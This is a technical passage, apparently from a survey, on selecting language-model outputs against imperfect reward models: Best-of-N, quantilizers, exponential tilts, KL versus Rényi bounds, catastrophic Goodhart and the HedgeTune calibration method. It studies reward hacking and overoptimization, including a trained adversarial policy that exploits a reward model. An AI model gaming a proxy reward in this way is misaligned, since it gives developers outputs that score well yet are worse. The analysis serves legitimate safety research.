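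Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. Let s be the model's solve rate, t the chance that a correct answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. The total pass rate is then A = st + (1 − s)f. If the developer draws N answers and returns a random one that passed, the chance of returning a correct answer is

(st/A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

In the example, this rises from 18% at N = 1 to 75% at N = 10 and levels off at 82%. The limit, st/A, is the share of passing answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for training data collected this way and finds that accepted answers are more often wrong when the model is weaker.

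The formula shows how accurate a check has to be. Suppose the developer wants 90% of accepted answers to be correct, and the check passes 90% of correct answers. If the model solves the problem half the time, the check can pass up to 10% of wrong answers. If the model solves it 1% of the time, the check can pass only about 0.1% of wrong answers. So the same check may be reliable enough for a strong model but not for a weak one.

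Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this with models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. For each problem in two sets of coding problems, they sampled programs until one passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited samples, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

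They also subtracted a penalty for returning a wrong program. The best number of attempts, N, was often below ten, and it could be zero when the penalty exceeded the reward for a correct program. A peak at a moderate N comes from mixing problems of different difficulty. On a single problem, more draws always help if passing programs are worth returning on average, and otherwise the developer should draw none. Suppose half the problems have a solve rate of 50% and half have 1%, with the same tests as before and a penalty equal to the reward. The average result peaks at 0.34 when N = 5 and falls to 0.12 by N = 50. By then the model has already passed the tests on the easy problems, and most of the new passes are wrong programs for the hard ones.

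### Checks that share a mistake

Repeating a check helps less when its errors are correlated. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote among judges raises the limit on accuracy only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Real judges met this condition on GPQA, a set of science questions, but not on MATH-500.

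*Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding tasks that contain a false premise. The verifier wrote tests that were used to select among 64 programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often a wrong program was chosen when a correct one was available. The paper attributes this to contaminated evidence in the tests, which more tests of the same kind don't fix.

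A correct final answer may not fully measure what the developer wants. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic grading and grading by hand at every N. Some answers that passed the automatic check came from reasoning with jumps or logical errors.

Better checks are the direct remedy for checking errors. *T1* (2025) adds a check that uses external tools, and proves in a toy case with two possible outputs that a more accurate verifier makes Best-of-N more likely to return the correct one. A developer can also measure the errors and plan around them. Iyengar used a small set of labelled examples to choose the models, the number of draws and the amount of checking. The resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on new tasks, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points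 in at least one setting. This supports maximizing on tasks where the developer can obtain such labels.

### Errors left out of the expectation

Defenders of the other positions can accept the argument about averages and still deny that anyone knows m(y). The reward model supplies r(y), and converting it to m(y) requires error rates for the outputs that optimization will select. A labelled sample may contain many answers that pass a pass/fail check, but when the reward is a learned score, the outputs that matter are at the very top, where examples are scarcest. Those outputs matter because, under Iyengar's formula for choosing the highest score, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest scores as N grows, however accurate the scores are elsewhere.

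In the three-output example, a developer who reviews base-model outputs but doesn't see C will find that the reward model is exactly right on the outputs reviewed. The developer might then reasonably trust its score of 6 for C, return C every time and get −10. The developer maximized correctly but used a wrong estimate of the reward. Choosing from a small pool of outputs doesn't always prevent this. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) reports that even Best-of-N easily exploited a learned reward model that scored individual reasoning steps.

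The maximizer can answer that m(y) should allow for errors nobody has identified. That allowance would have to be larger for rare outputs and for scores far outside the range seen in the reward model's training, so it would be much like a pessimist's penalty. The developer can then maximize the penalized score without randomizing, as Yu and colleagues did. Much of the disagreement with the pessimists is therefore about how to estimate m(y).

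A developer may be able to defend a limit on the base model's average hidden cost but be unable to credibly identify which outputs incur it. That developer can use Taylor's guarantee but has no reliable m(y) to maximize.

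## What an exponential tilt guarantees, and when it guarantees nothing

Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers uses two numbers: k, the base model's average hidden cost, and M, the largest factor by which a method multiplies any output's probability. Since hidden cost is never negative, the method's expected hidden cost is at most Mk. The same argument covers a tilted distribution if M is finite and the developer can work out how large it is.

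### The largest probability ratio

M is at most 1/q for a quantilizer, and at most N for both Best-of-N and Soft Best-of-N.

For the two tilts, M depends on the scores. Let g be the gap between the highest score and the base model's average score. The linear tilt of Huang and colleagues multiplies each output's probability by max(0, λ(r(y) − t)), and these multipliers average 1 under the base model. Without the cut-off at zero the average could only be lower, so λ(average score − t) is at most 1. The multiplier for the top-scoring output is larger than this by λg, which gives

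M ≤ 1 + λg.

The exponential tilt multiplies the top output's probability by exp(λ × top score)/Z. Z is the average of exp(λ r) under the base model, and the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Therefore

M ≤ exp(λg).

The gap g is at most R, the full range of the scores, so a developer who knows only the range can use exp(λR) as an upper bound on exp(λg).

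| λg | Limit on M, linear tilt | Limit on M, exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 148 |
| 10 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 20 | 21 | 485 million |

Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a catastrophic output on each draw. At λg = 10, the upper bound on that chance is 11 in a million under the linear tilt and 2.2% under the exponential tilt. At λg = 20, the exponential tilt's bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe on every draw.

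The exponential tilt can come close to its limit when nearly all base-model outputs score about the same and a rare one scores far higher. In the three-output example, g is about 5.8. At λ = 1, the limit is 329, and the tilt makes C 198 times more likely. With k = 0.016, the expected hidden cost is 3.2, compared with 0.16 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1 and 0.11 for the linear tilt at λ = 1.

Soft Best-of-N has a smaller limit than either of its ingredients. If y is among the draws, the other N − 1 draws each have at least the lowest possible weight, so y's probability rises by a factor of at most

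N exp(λR) / (exp(λR) + N − 1).

This is at most the smaller of N and exp(λR). With N = 100 draws and λR = 10, it is 99.6, and the number of draws provides nearly all the protection. With the same number of draws and λR = 2.3, it is 9.2, and the weak tilt provides most of the protection.

The limit exp(λR) is useful only if the scores have a known range. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that most reward models end in a linear layer that outputs one unbounded number. Measuring the range in a sample of outputs is not enough, because the outputs that matter may be too rare to appear in it.

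### What a limit on KL guarantees

Developers who train towards a tilted distribution usually track its KL divergence from the base model, not its largest ratio. KL also limits hidden cost, but only with a stronger assumption about the cost. The proof that the tilted distribution maximizes the penalized objective works for any function in place of the reward. Substituting the hidden cost c for r, and any positive number s for λ, gives

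Σ p(y) c(y) ≤ (1/s) [KL(p‖p0) + log Σ p0(y) exp(s c(y))].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. To use it, a developer has to know that the average of exp(s c(y)) under the base model is finite for some s, and roughly how large that average is. This is much harder to establish than the ordinary average k, because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare outputs where c(y) is very large.

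Mroueh uses the inequality to show that if the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian (roughly, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ²), the expected proxy reward can rise by at most σ√(2 KL). The same argument bounds a sub-Gaussian hidden cost by k + σ√(2 KL).

A limit on the coverage coefficient falls in between. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the pessimists apply to reward errors, also gives

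Σ p(y) c(y) ≤ √(cov(p) Σ p0(y) c(y)²),

and this needs only a finite mean square for the cost.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a largest ratio of 10, a coverage coefficient of 10 and a KL of 2.30. Suppose a developer knows only one of these figures about a policy. The table shows the highest probability the policy could give to an event that is very rare under the base model.

| Known limit | What must be finite under the base model | Base chance one in a million | Base chance one in a billion |
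|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio 10 | Average cost | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Coverage 10 | Mean square of cost | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| KL 2.30 | Average of exp(s × cost) | 20% | 13% |

When the event becomes a thousand times rarer, the highest probability a policy can give it falls by a factor of a thousand under the limit on the ratio, by a factor of about 32 under the limit on coverage, and by only about a third under the limit on KL. A modest KL is therefore almost no evidence that a policy avoids rare disasters.

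All three measures belong to one family. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with the Rényi divergence of order α,

(1/(α − 1)) log Σ p0(y) (p(y)/p0(y))^α.

As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. For a limit on the divergence of any order above 1, they show that the highest expected proxy reward comes from multiplying probabilities in proportion to

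max(0, r(y) − t)^(1/(α − 1)).

At α = 2, the formula gives the linear tilt. As α grows, the exponent shrinks to zero and every output above t gets the same multiplier, which makes a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, the exponent becomes very large and the formula approaches the exponential tilt. This is the end of the family where the guarantee requires the strongest assumption about the cost.

### Replacing scores with percentiles

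The exponential tilt has a much smaller limit if the developer tilts by an output's percentile, Q(y), instead of its raw score, as in the distribution that Gui and colleagues derived. If scores never tie, Q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model, so Z = (exp(λ) − 1)/λ, and the largest ratio is

exp(λ)/Z = λ / (1 − exp(−λ)).

For large λ, this is barely more than λ. At λ = 10 it is 10, while exp(λR) would allow 22,026. The table compares four methods that can each make an output at most ten times as likely.

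| Method | Coverage | KL | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10.0 | 2.30 | 0.950 |
| Linear tilt, λ = 50 | 6.7 | 1.80 | 0.933 |
| Best-of-10 | 5.3 | 1.40 | 0.909 |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 10 | 5.0 | 1.30 | 0.900 |

All four methods have the same worst-case hidden cost, 10k, so the quantilizer is the best choice by Taylor's standard. The ranking changes if the developer holds a different measure fixed. The next table gives each method's mean percentile once its strength is adjusted to meet the limit.

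| Fixed limit | Quantilizer | Linear tilt | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio 10 | 0.950 | 0.933 | 0.900 |
| Coverage 5 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| KL 1.30 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.900 |

Each method does best when judged by the measure it was designed around. No distribution achieves more proxy reward than the exponential tilt at the same KL, but this theorem is a reason to use the tilt only if KL is the right measure of risk. KL is the wrong measure if the danger is a rare output that does serious hidden harm.

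The mean percentile is also the win rate against a fresh draw from the base model, as judged by the proxy. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that expected true reward may not be meaningful in many practical settings, and that win rate is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models. They prove that earlier methods are suboptimal when measured by win rate, and that Best-of-N can still lead to reward hacking, which a simple variant eliminates. Huang and colleagues analyze regret rather than win rate, so the choice of objective matters as well as the choice of divergence.

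Percentiles also help in the three-output example, where they are 0.9 for A, 0.999 for B and 1 for C. An exponential tilt of these percentiles at λ = 100 returns B 98.9% of the time and C 1.1%, for an expected true reward of 1.87. The quantilizer achieved 1.88, and exponential tilts of the raw scores achieve at most 0.29. C gains little from its inflated score under the percentile tilt because its percentile is only 0.001 above B's. But using percentiles discards any information in the size of the scores. If C's true reward were as high as its score, this tilt would still return it only 1.1% of the time.

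### Errors that have nothing to do with quality

A developer who knows something about the reward model's errors may not need a limit on M. Write the proxy reward as r = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and suppose V and X are independent under the base model. The tilt's multiplier then splits into two factors:

exp(λ r) = exp(λ V) × exp(λ X).

The first factor acts only on V and the second only on X. If both factors have finite averages, V has the same distribution as if the developer had tilted by the true reward at the same λ.

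In the simplest case, the true reward V and the error X are normally distributed with variances σV² and σX². The tilt then raises the expected true reward by λσV² and the expected error by λσX². Neither variance changes, and the KL is λ²(σV² + σX²)/2. With σV = 1 and σX = 2, a tilt at λ = 1 raises the expected proxy reward by 5 points, of which 4 are error, at a KL of 2.5. The other point is a gain in true reward, and this gain grows in proportion to λ.

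The errors do use up KL. With a perfect reward model, the same 2.5 nats would have raised the true reward by 2.24 points instead of 1. No other method that uses only the score avoids this loss, because in the normal case a fifth of any rise in the score is real, regardless of how the developer selects. Normal scores have no upper limit, so the largest ratio is infinite and Taylor's bound guarantees nothing; the tilt works here because of the assumption about errors.

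*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the expected true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. "Light-tailed" means that large values are at least exponentially rare. The theorem applies only if the optimum exists, and it may not exist when the tails are exactly exponential. For example, if a reward exceeds x with probability exp(−x), Z is infinite once λ reaches 1.

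This argument depends on V and X being independent. Suppose instead that they are jointly normal with the same variances as before but negatively correlated, so that worse outputs tend to get larger errors. The tilt then changes the expected true reward by λ(σV² + Cov(V, X)). With σV = 1 and σX = 2, this change is negative when the correlation is below −0.5, and every increase in λ lowers the expected true reward. The three-output example has this kind of dependence, since the only error is on the worst output.

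### Heavy-tailed rewards

When a reward is heavy-tailed, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The multiplier exp(λ r) then grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite for every positive λ. The tilted distribution doesn't exist, and the penalized objective has no maximum because its best value, (log Z)/λ, is infinite. Making the penalty heavier doesn't change this.

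Kwa and colleagues show how badly a KL penalty can fail here. For any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite mean, and any target however high, some distribution has a mean above the target and a KL from the base as close to zero as one likes. Their proof constructs it. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, scaling all of them up by the same factor. These rewards all exceed t, so together they add about c or more to the mean. The KL is roughly

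(c/t) × log(1/P(r > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises, while the gain doesn't.

Suppose the base model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so the mean reward is 1.5. The table shows three policies built this way.

| Threshold | Base chance of exceeding it | New chance | Gain in proxy reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
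| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.01% | 150,000 | 0.005 |

From each row to the next, the gain grows a hundredfold and the KL shrinks. If the reward instead exceeded x with probability exp(−x), giving rewards above 1,000 a 1% chance would require 9.9 nats of KL for a gain of 10 points. Kwa and colleagues prove the general converse, that when the tail is light, a limit on KL also limits the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does.

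Together, the two results give what the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the KL goes to zero. The expected true reward is then no higher than the base model's. The paper extends the result to a language model that writes one token at a time and gets a reward for the finished text.

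The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that these low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL would both grow, in which case the true reward could grow too. When a developer holds KL to a fixed target, they expect the true reward to improve little, because making rare exploits more extreme raises the proxy reward without increasing KL. They support this expectation with a simple model of the trade-off, not a proof.

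A real language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so Z is always finite and no reward is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. The tilt can then be extremely sensitive to λ. Suppose one output in a billion scores 1,000 and all the others score within a few points of zero. The tilted distribution produces the extreme output about 0.3% of the time at λ = 0.015 and 98.6% of the time at λ = 0.025. Even at the higher λ, a 2-point lead among the other outputs multiplies relative probability by only 1.05, so the extreme output dominates before the tilt usefully favors the better outputs among the rest.

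Limiting the probability ratio prevents this. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can't raise the mean reward above 3.2 in the 1/x³ case. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also keeps the gain finite for rewards that, after rescaling, exceed x with probability at most about exp(−x^θ). These tails are heavy when θ is below 1. For the same class of rewards, the gain from Best-of-N grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ). At θ = 0.5, going from ten draws to a thousand can therefore multiply this bound by about nine.

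### Keeping only the highest scores

Limiting the ratio keeps the proxy reward from growing without bound, but it doesn't ensure that selection improves the true reward. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that samples from the base distribution given that the proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This policy is a quantilizer, and raising the threshold lowers q.

If the true reward V and the error X are independent, X meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's, then the expected true reward of outputs with V + X above a threshold approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high sum almost always comes from an enormous error, and outputs with enormous errors are no better than usual on average. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential (with a mild regularity condition)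 and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit.

In a small example that shows both patterns, the true reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the base model's average true reward is 1. The error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed version and exp(−x) in the exponential version.

| Threshold | Share kept, heavy-tailed error | True reward, heavy-tailed error | True reward, exponential error |
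|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 1.93 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.15% | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| 100 | One in a million | 1.03 | 1.76 |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection nearly doubles the true reward, but extreme selection loses almost all of that gain. The true reward falls back to the base model's average but not below it, so independent errors make extreme selection useless but not harmful. The exponential error is the borderline case, where raising the threshold doesn't change the true reward. With a normally distributed error, the true reward would approach its maximum of 2 as the threshold rises.

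Kwa and colleagues show that light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that true reward keeps rising under stronger selection if the error depends on true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward V is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, so the reward model is unbiased. But very high scores come far more often from mediocre outputs with large errors than from excellent outputs with none, so extreme selection favours mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as 0. The limit should be 1, because the normal tail favours the upper end of the mediocre range, but true reward still levels off however hard the developer selects. An exponential tilt approaches the same limit as λ grows.

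### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. They give more weight to the results on the Llama text, because Llama is a more realistic base model than random tokens.

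They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that returned the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Because the sequence was so improbable under Llama, the KL penalty would have been very large relative to the reward gained.

These results are reassuring about the particular failure in the theorem. They are weaker evidence about rare errors in general, because 16,000 samples will probably miss a one-in-a-million output, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. They also measure the proxy reward, not its error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed reward strong evidence of a light-tailed error, though they acknowledge that two heavy tails could cancel.

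Light tails also make it harder to explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, since independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause it. Kwa and colleagues think that errors and true reward probably depend on each other, as they do in the three-output example. They say it's also possible that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

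Later work has mostly created heavy tails on purpose. Zhang and colleagues say that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping each score's sign. This preserves the ranking and stretches the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the stretched scores and took a stronger reward model's score as the gold standard. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as training moved away from the base model. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and then levelled off.

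The penalty's coefficient was the same throughout. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so higher orders also penalized any given policy at least as heavily as lower orders did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty overall.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model with token sequences that need not make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the trained model's rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. This is evidence that an optimizer can produce extreme scores without anyone stretching them. The theorem's condition concerns the base model's rewards before training, so this experiment doesn't test it directly.

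In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) measured the tail of the score distribution for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt. The tails ranged from light to heavy, but they use these terms differently from Kwa and colleagues, who are concerned with rare responses that score far above the rest. Hsu, Lei and Chen scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and model the chance that a response scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). They call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many responses score close to the maximum.

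If the whole distribution followed this formula, an exponential tilt at λ = 10 would multiply the top response's probability by only 1.3 at κ = 10, which is a heavy tail in Hsu and colleagues' sense. The factor would be 10 at κ = 1, where scores are spread evenly, and about 5,100 at κ = 0.1, the midpoint they used in this experiment. Their advice to be more pessimistic when tails are heavy therefore doesn't carry over to rare extreme scores. Their measurements do show that a single λ can allow very different probability ratios on different prompts, even when every score lies in the same range.

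### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping the reward also gives it a known range R, which limits the probability ratio to exp(λR). In the three-output example, capping scores at 3 reduces C's score from 6 to 3 and leaves A and B unchanged. The tilt at λ = 1 then returns C 1.2% of the time instead of 20%, and the expected true reward rises from −1.26 to 0.76.

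The limit has to apply to each output's reward. Kwa and colleagues show that passing the average reward through a bounded function makes the problem worse. Beyond a certain point, raising the average adds almost nothing to the objective, so the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence from the base model. With a heavy-tailed proxy, it can keep a very high average at almost no KL through rare exploits, and its true reward stays close to the base model's.

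Clipping is harmless only if scores beyond the limit carry little information about quality. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely clip changes in Atari game scores to between −1 and 1. In other tasks, the developer cares about the extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where financial returns really are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips its profits and losses, the agent has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than one that just reaches the limit.

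## How strong the tilt should be

Clipping the reward limits the damage a given λ can do, but the developer still has to choose λ. The developer can test whether a given value is too high if enough outputs have true-reward labels.

### Where the true reward peaks

The logarithm of an output's tilted probability is log p0(y) + λ r(y) − log Z. Its slope in λ is r(y) − E[r(y)], because log Z rises at a rate equal to the expected proxy reward. A small increase in λ therefore makes outputs with above-average scores likelier and the rest less likely. If r*(y) is the true reward, the effect on its average is

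d/dλ E[r*(y)] = Σ p(y) r*(y) (r(y) − E[r(y)]) = Cov(r*(y), r(y)).

These averages are taken over the tilted distribution at the current λ, not the base model. A stronger tilt helps as long as true and proxy reward have positive covariance under that tilted distribution. The best λ is where this covariance falls to zero, if it ever does. The figures for the three-output example are as follows.

| λ | P(C) | Covariance | Expected true reward |
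|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.42 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | −0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.198 | −8.05 | −1.26 |

The covariance crosses zero just above λ = 0.42, where the true reward peaks. At that point the tilt returns C only 1.1% of the time, but C's score and true reward are so far apart that C cancels the benefit from B. This can't be predicted from the covariance under the base model, which is 0.30.

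Too strong a tilt reduces the true reward much more here than too weak a tilt. Halving the best λ lowers the true reward to 0.25, while doubling it lowers the reward to −0.30. A developer who is unsure of the best value should therefore err on the low side.

### Whether there is only one peak

Stopping at the first peak is a good rule only if the true reward doesn't rise again, to a higher level, under stronger optimization. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that rules out such a rise. They replace each score with its percentile u among the base model's outputs and treat the true reward as a function of u, averaging it over all outputs at the same percentile. They assume that this function is bounded and that a stronger setting multiplies probabilities by a factor that grows with u, a property called a monotone likelihood ratio. Best-of-N and the exponential tilt both have this property.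 For example, going from 10 draws to 20 in best-of-N multiplies the density at u by 2u^10. The theorem also requires a similar condition on how the density responds to small changes in strength. Under these assumptions, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

The theorem does not hold in general. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. The expected true reward under Best-of-N is 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 near N = 45 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. It has two turning points, although the example meets all the theorem's conditions. The proof wrongly applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of the tilt. The conclusion does hold for Best-of-N and the exponential tilt if the true reward changes direction at most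 once as the percentile rises, as it does from A to B to C.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes according to how true reward changes at the two ends of the ranking.

| Regime | True reward near the lowest scores | True reward near the highest scores | Predicted effect of stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Helps throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Helps, then hurts |
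| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Hurts, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Hurts throughout |

The top of the ranking determines the result of very strong optimization. Weak optimization depends on the covariance across all of the base model's outputs, so the bottom of the ranking is a poor guide to it. If the true reward rises steadily up to the 10th percentile and falls steadily from there, we would expect an initial gain from the table, but even Best-of-2 does worse than the base model.

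### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a sampling method, Best-of-Poisson, that comes close to the exponential tilt of percentiles. It picks a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, draws one more output than that number, and returns the output with the highest score. The density of the returned percentile is

(1 + μu) exp(−μ(1 − u)),

while the tilt's density is proportional to exp(λu). When the two have the same expected percentile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the base model exceeds the tilt's by at most about 0.007. Best-of-2 exceeds it by 0.02. Best-of-Poisson can also take any strength in between whole values of N, because μ need not be a whole number.

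Best-of-Poisson closely matches the tilt of percentiles, but a tilt of raw scores can behave very differently. With μ = 9, Best-of-Poisson draws ten outputs on average and multiplies any output's probability by at most ten. In the three-output example, it returns C 1% of the time and earns 1.15, close to the 1.18 of Best-of-10 and far above anything the raw-score tilt achieves.

To choose the strength, Khalaf and colleagues use an algorithm called HedgeTune:

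1. Collect outputs with both a proxy score and a true score, and convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
2. For a trial value of N, μ or λ, use the labelled outputs to estimate the slope of expected true reward.
3. Search for the value at which the slope is zero, for instance by bisection, and round it if it is a number of draws.

For Best-of-N, the slope is the average of r*(u)(1/N + log u) over the percentiles it returns. For Soft Best-of-N with a fixed number of draws, the slope is the covariance of true reward and percentile within a pool of draws, averaged over many simulated pools. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover Soft Best-of-N, and that its slope is harder to estimate reliably.

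They check the algorithm on a case with a known answer. The true reward is proportional to u^12 (1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile, so the expected true reward of Best-of-N is proportional to

N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)).

If the highest possible true reward is 1, this rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to a peak of 0.68 at N = 12 and N = 13, which HedgeTune finds, then falls to 0.32 at N = 80.

### Hedging against corrupted and noisy scores

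Khalaf and colleagues then generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated a reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy by reversing the order of the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. They measured how often the selected summary had a true reward at least 10% higher than a random one's. With only the top 5% reversed, Soft Best-of-N with the best λ improved on Best-of-N by about 10% once N reached roughly 50.

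This corruption is mild because, as the paper defines it, the summary with the highest proxy score still has a true reward at the edge of the top 5%. The test therefore contains nothing like C. The developer in this experiment also has true scores for the prompt in question, which is the easiest case for calibration.

In a more realistic experiment based on the design of Coste and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger reward model, with and without flipping 25% of the labels. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was stronger with noisy labels and with less training data. Where it occurred, Soft Best-of-N with a suitable λ reached the same peak true reward as Best-of-N and then stayed almost level as N increased. Tuning λ therefore made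 the choice of N less important but didn't produce a higher true reward than Best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

In some runs every increase in N lowered the true reward, so the base model was the best policy. In others the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at large N. In such cases the strength where the slope is zero may be the worst instead of the best, so a developer has to check the true reward on both sides of it.

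### Tempering the base model and pooling several models

HedgeTune adjusts only the weight on the reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adjusts the weight on the base model too, by sampling from

p(y) ∝ p0(y)^α exp(λ r(y)).

The paper uses β for λ. Values of α above 1 concentrate probability on outputs that are already likely under the base model. At α = 0 the base model's probabilities have no influence, and a negative α favours outputs that are unlikely under the base model. Adding (α − 1) log p0(y) to λ r(y) and then tilting as usual gives the same distribution.

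The method extends to several models. A developer multiplies each model's log probability or reward score by a weight, adds the results, and takes the exponential. The resulting combination is called a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. Opinion pools usually have non-negative weights that sum to one, but SLOP allows any weights. To fit the weights, the developer draws candidate answers to a small set of prompts, labels them, and adjusts the weights step by step to raise the average true reward. For new prompts, one model generates the candidates, and the weighted scores determine which one to return.

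One test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The base model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gives its most likely answer. An artificial proxy rewarded a wrong answer at a chosen error rate. The only possible outputs were the letters A to E, so the target distribution could be sampled exactly. The combination of base model and proxy, fitted on 200 labelled questions, generally did better on the other 4,041 than either alone. When the proxy was very accurate, the best α was close to zero.

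A negative weight λ helped when the proxy was right less than 40% of the time, which is roughly the rate for guessing. Such a proxy is evidence against the answers it favours, and a negative λ used that evidence. With α fixed at 1 and λ not allowed below zero, which is essentially HedgeTune, the best choice for these proxies was λ = 0. Getting the gain from a negative λ depends on knowing that the proxy is worse than chance, which requires labels.

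The other test used GSM8K mathematics problems and four language models. Each model in turn generated up to 200 candidates, and all four scored them by average log probability per token. The table gives percent accuracy on 1,119 problems after fitting on 200 others, averaged over candidate pool sizes from 20 to 200. "Hard selection" means always returning the candidate with the highest weighted score.

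| Model that generates | One sample | SLOP, sampling | SLOP, hard selection | Best version of Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
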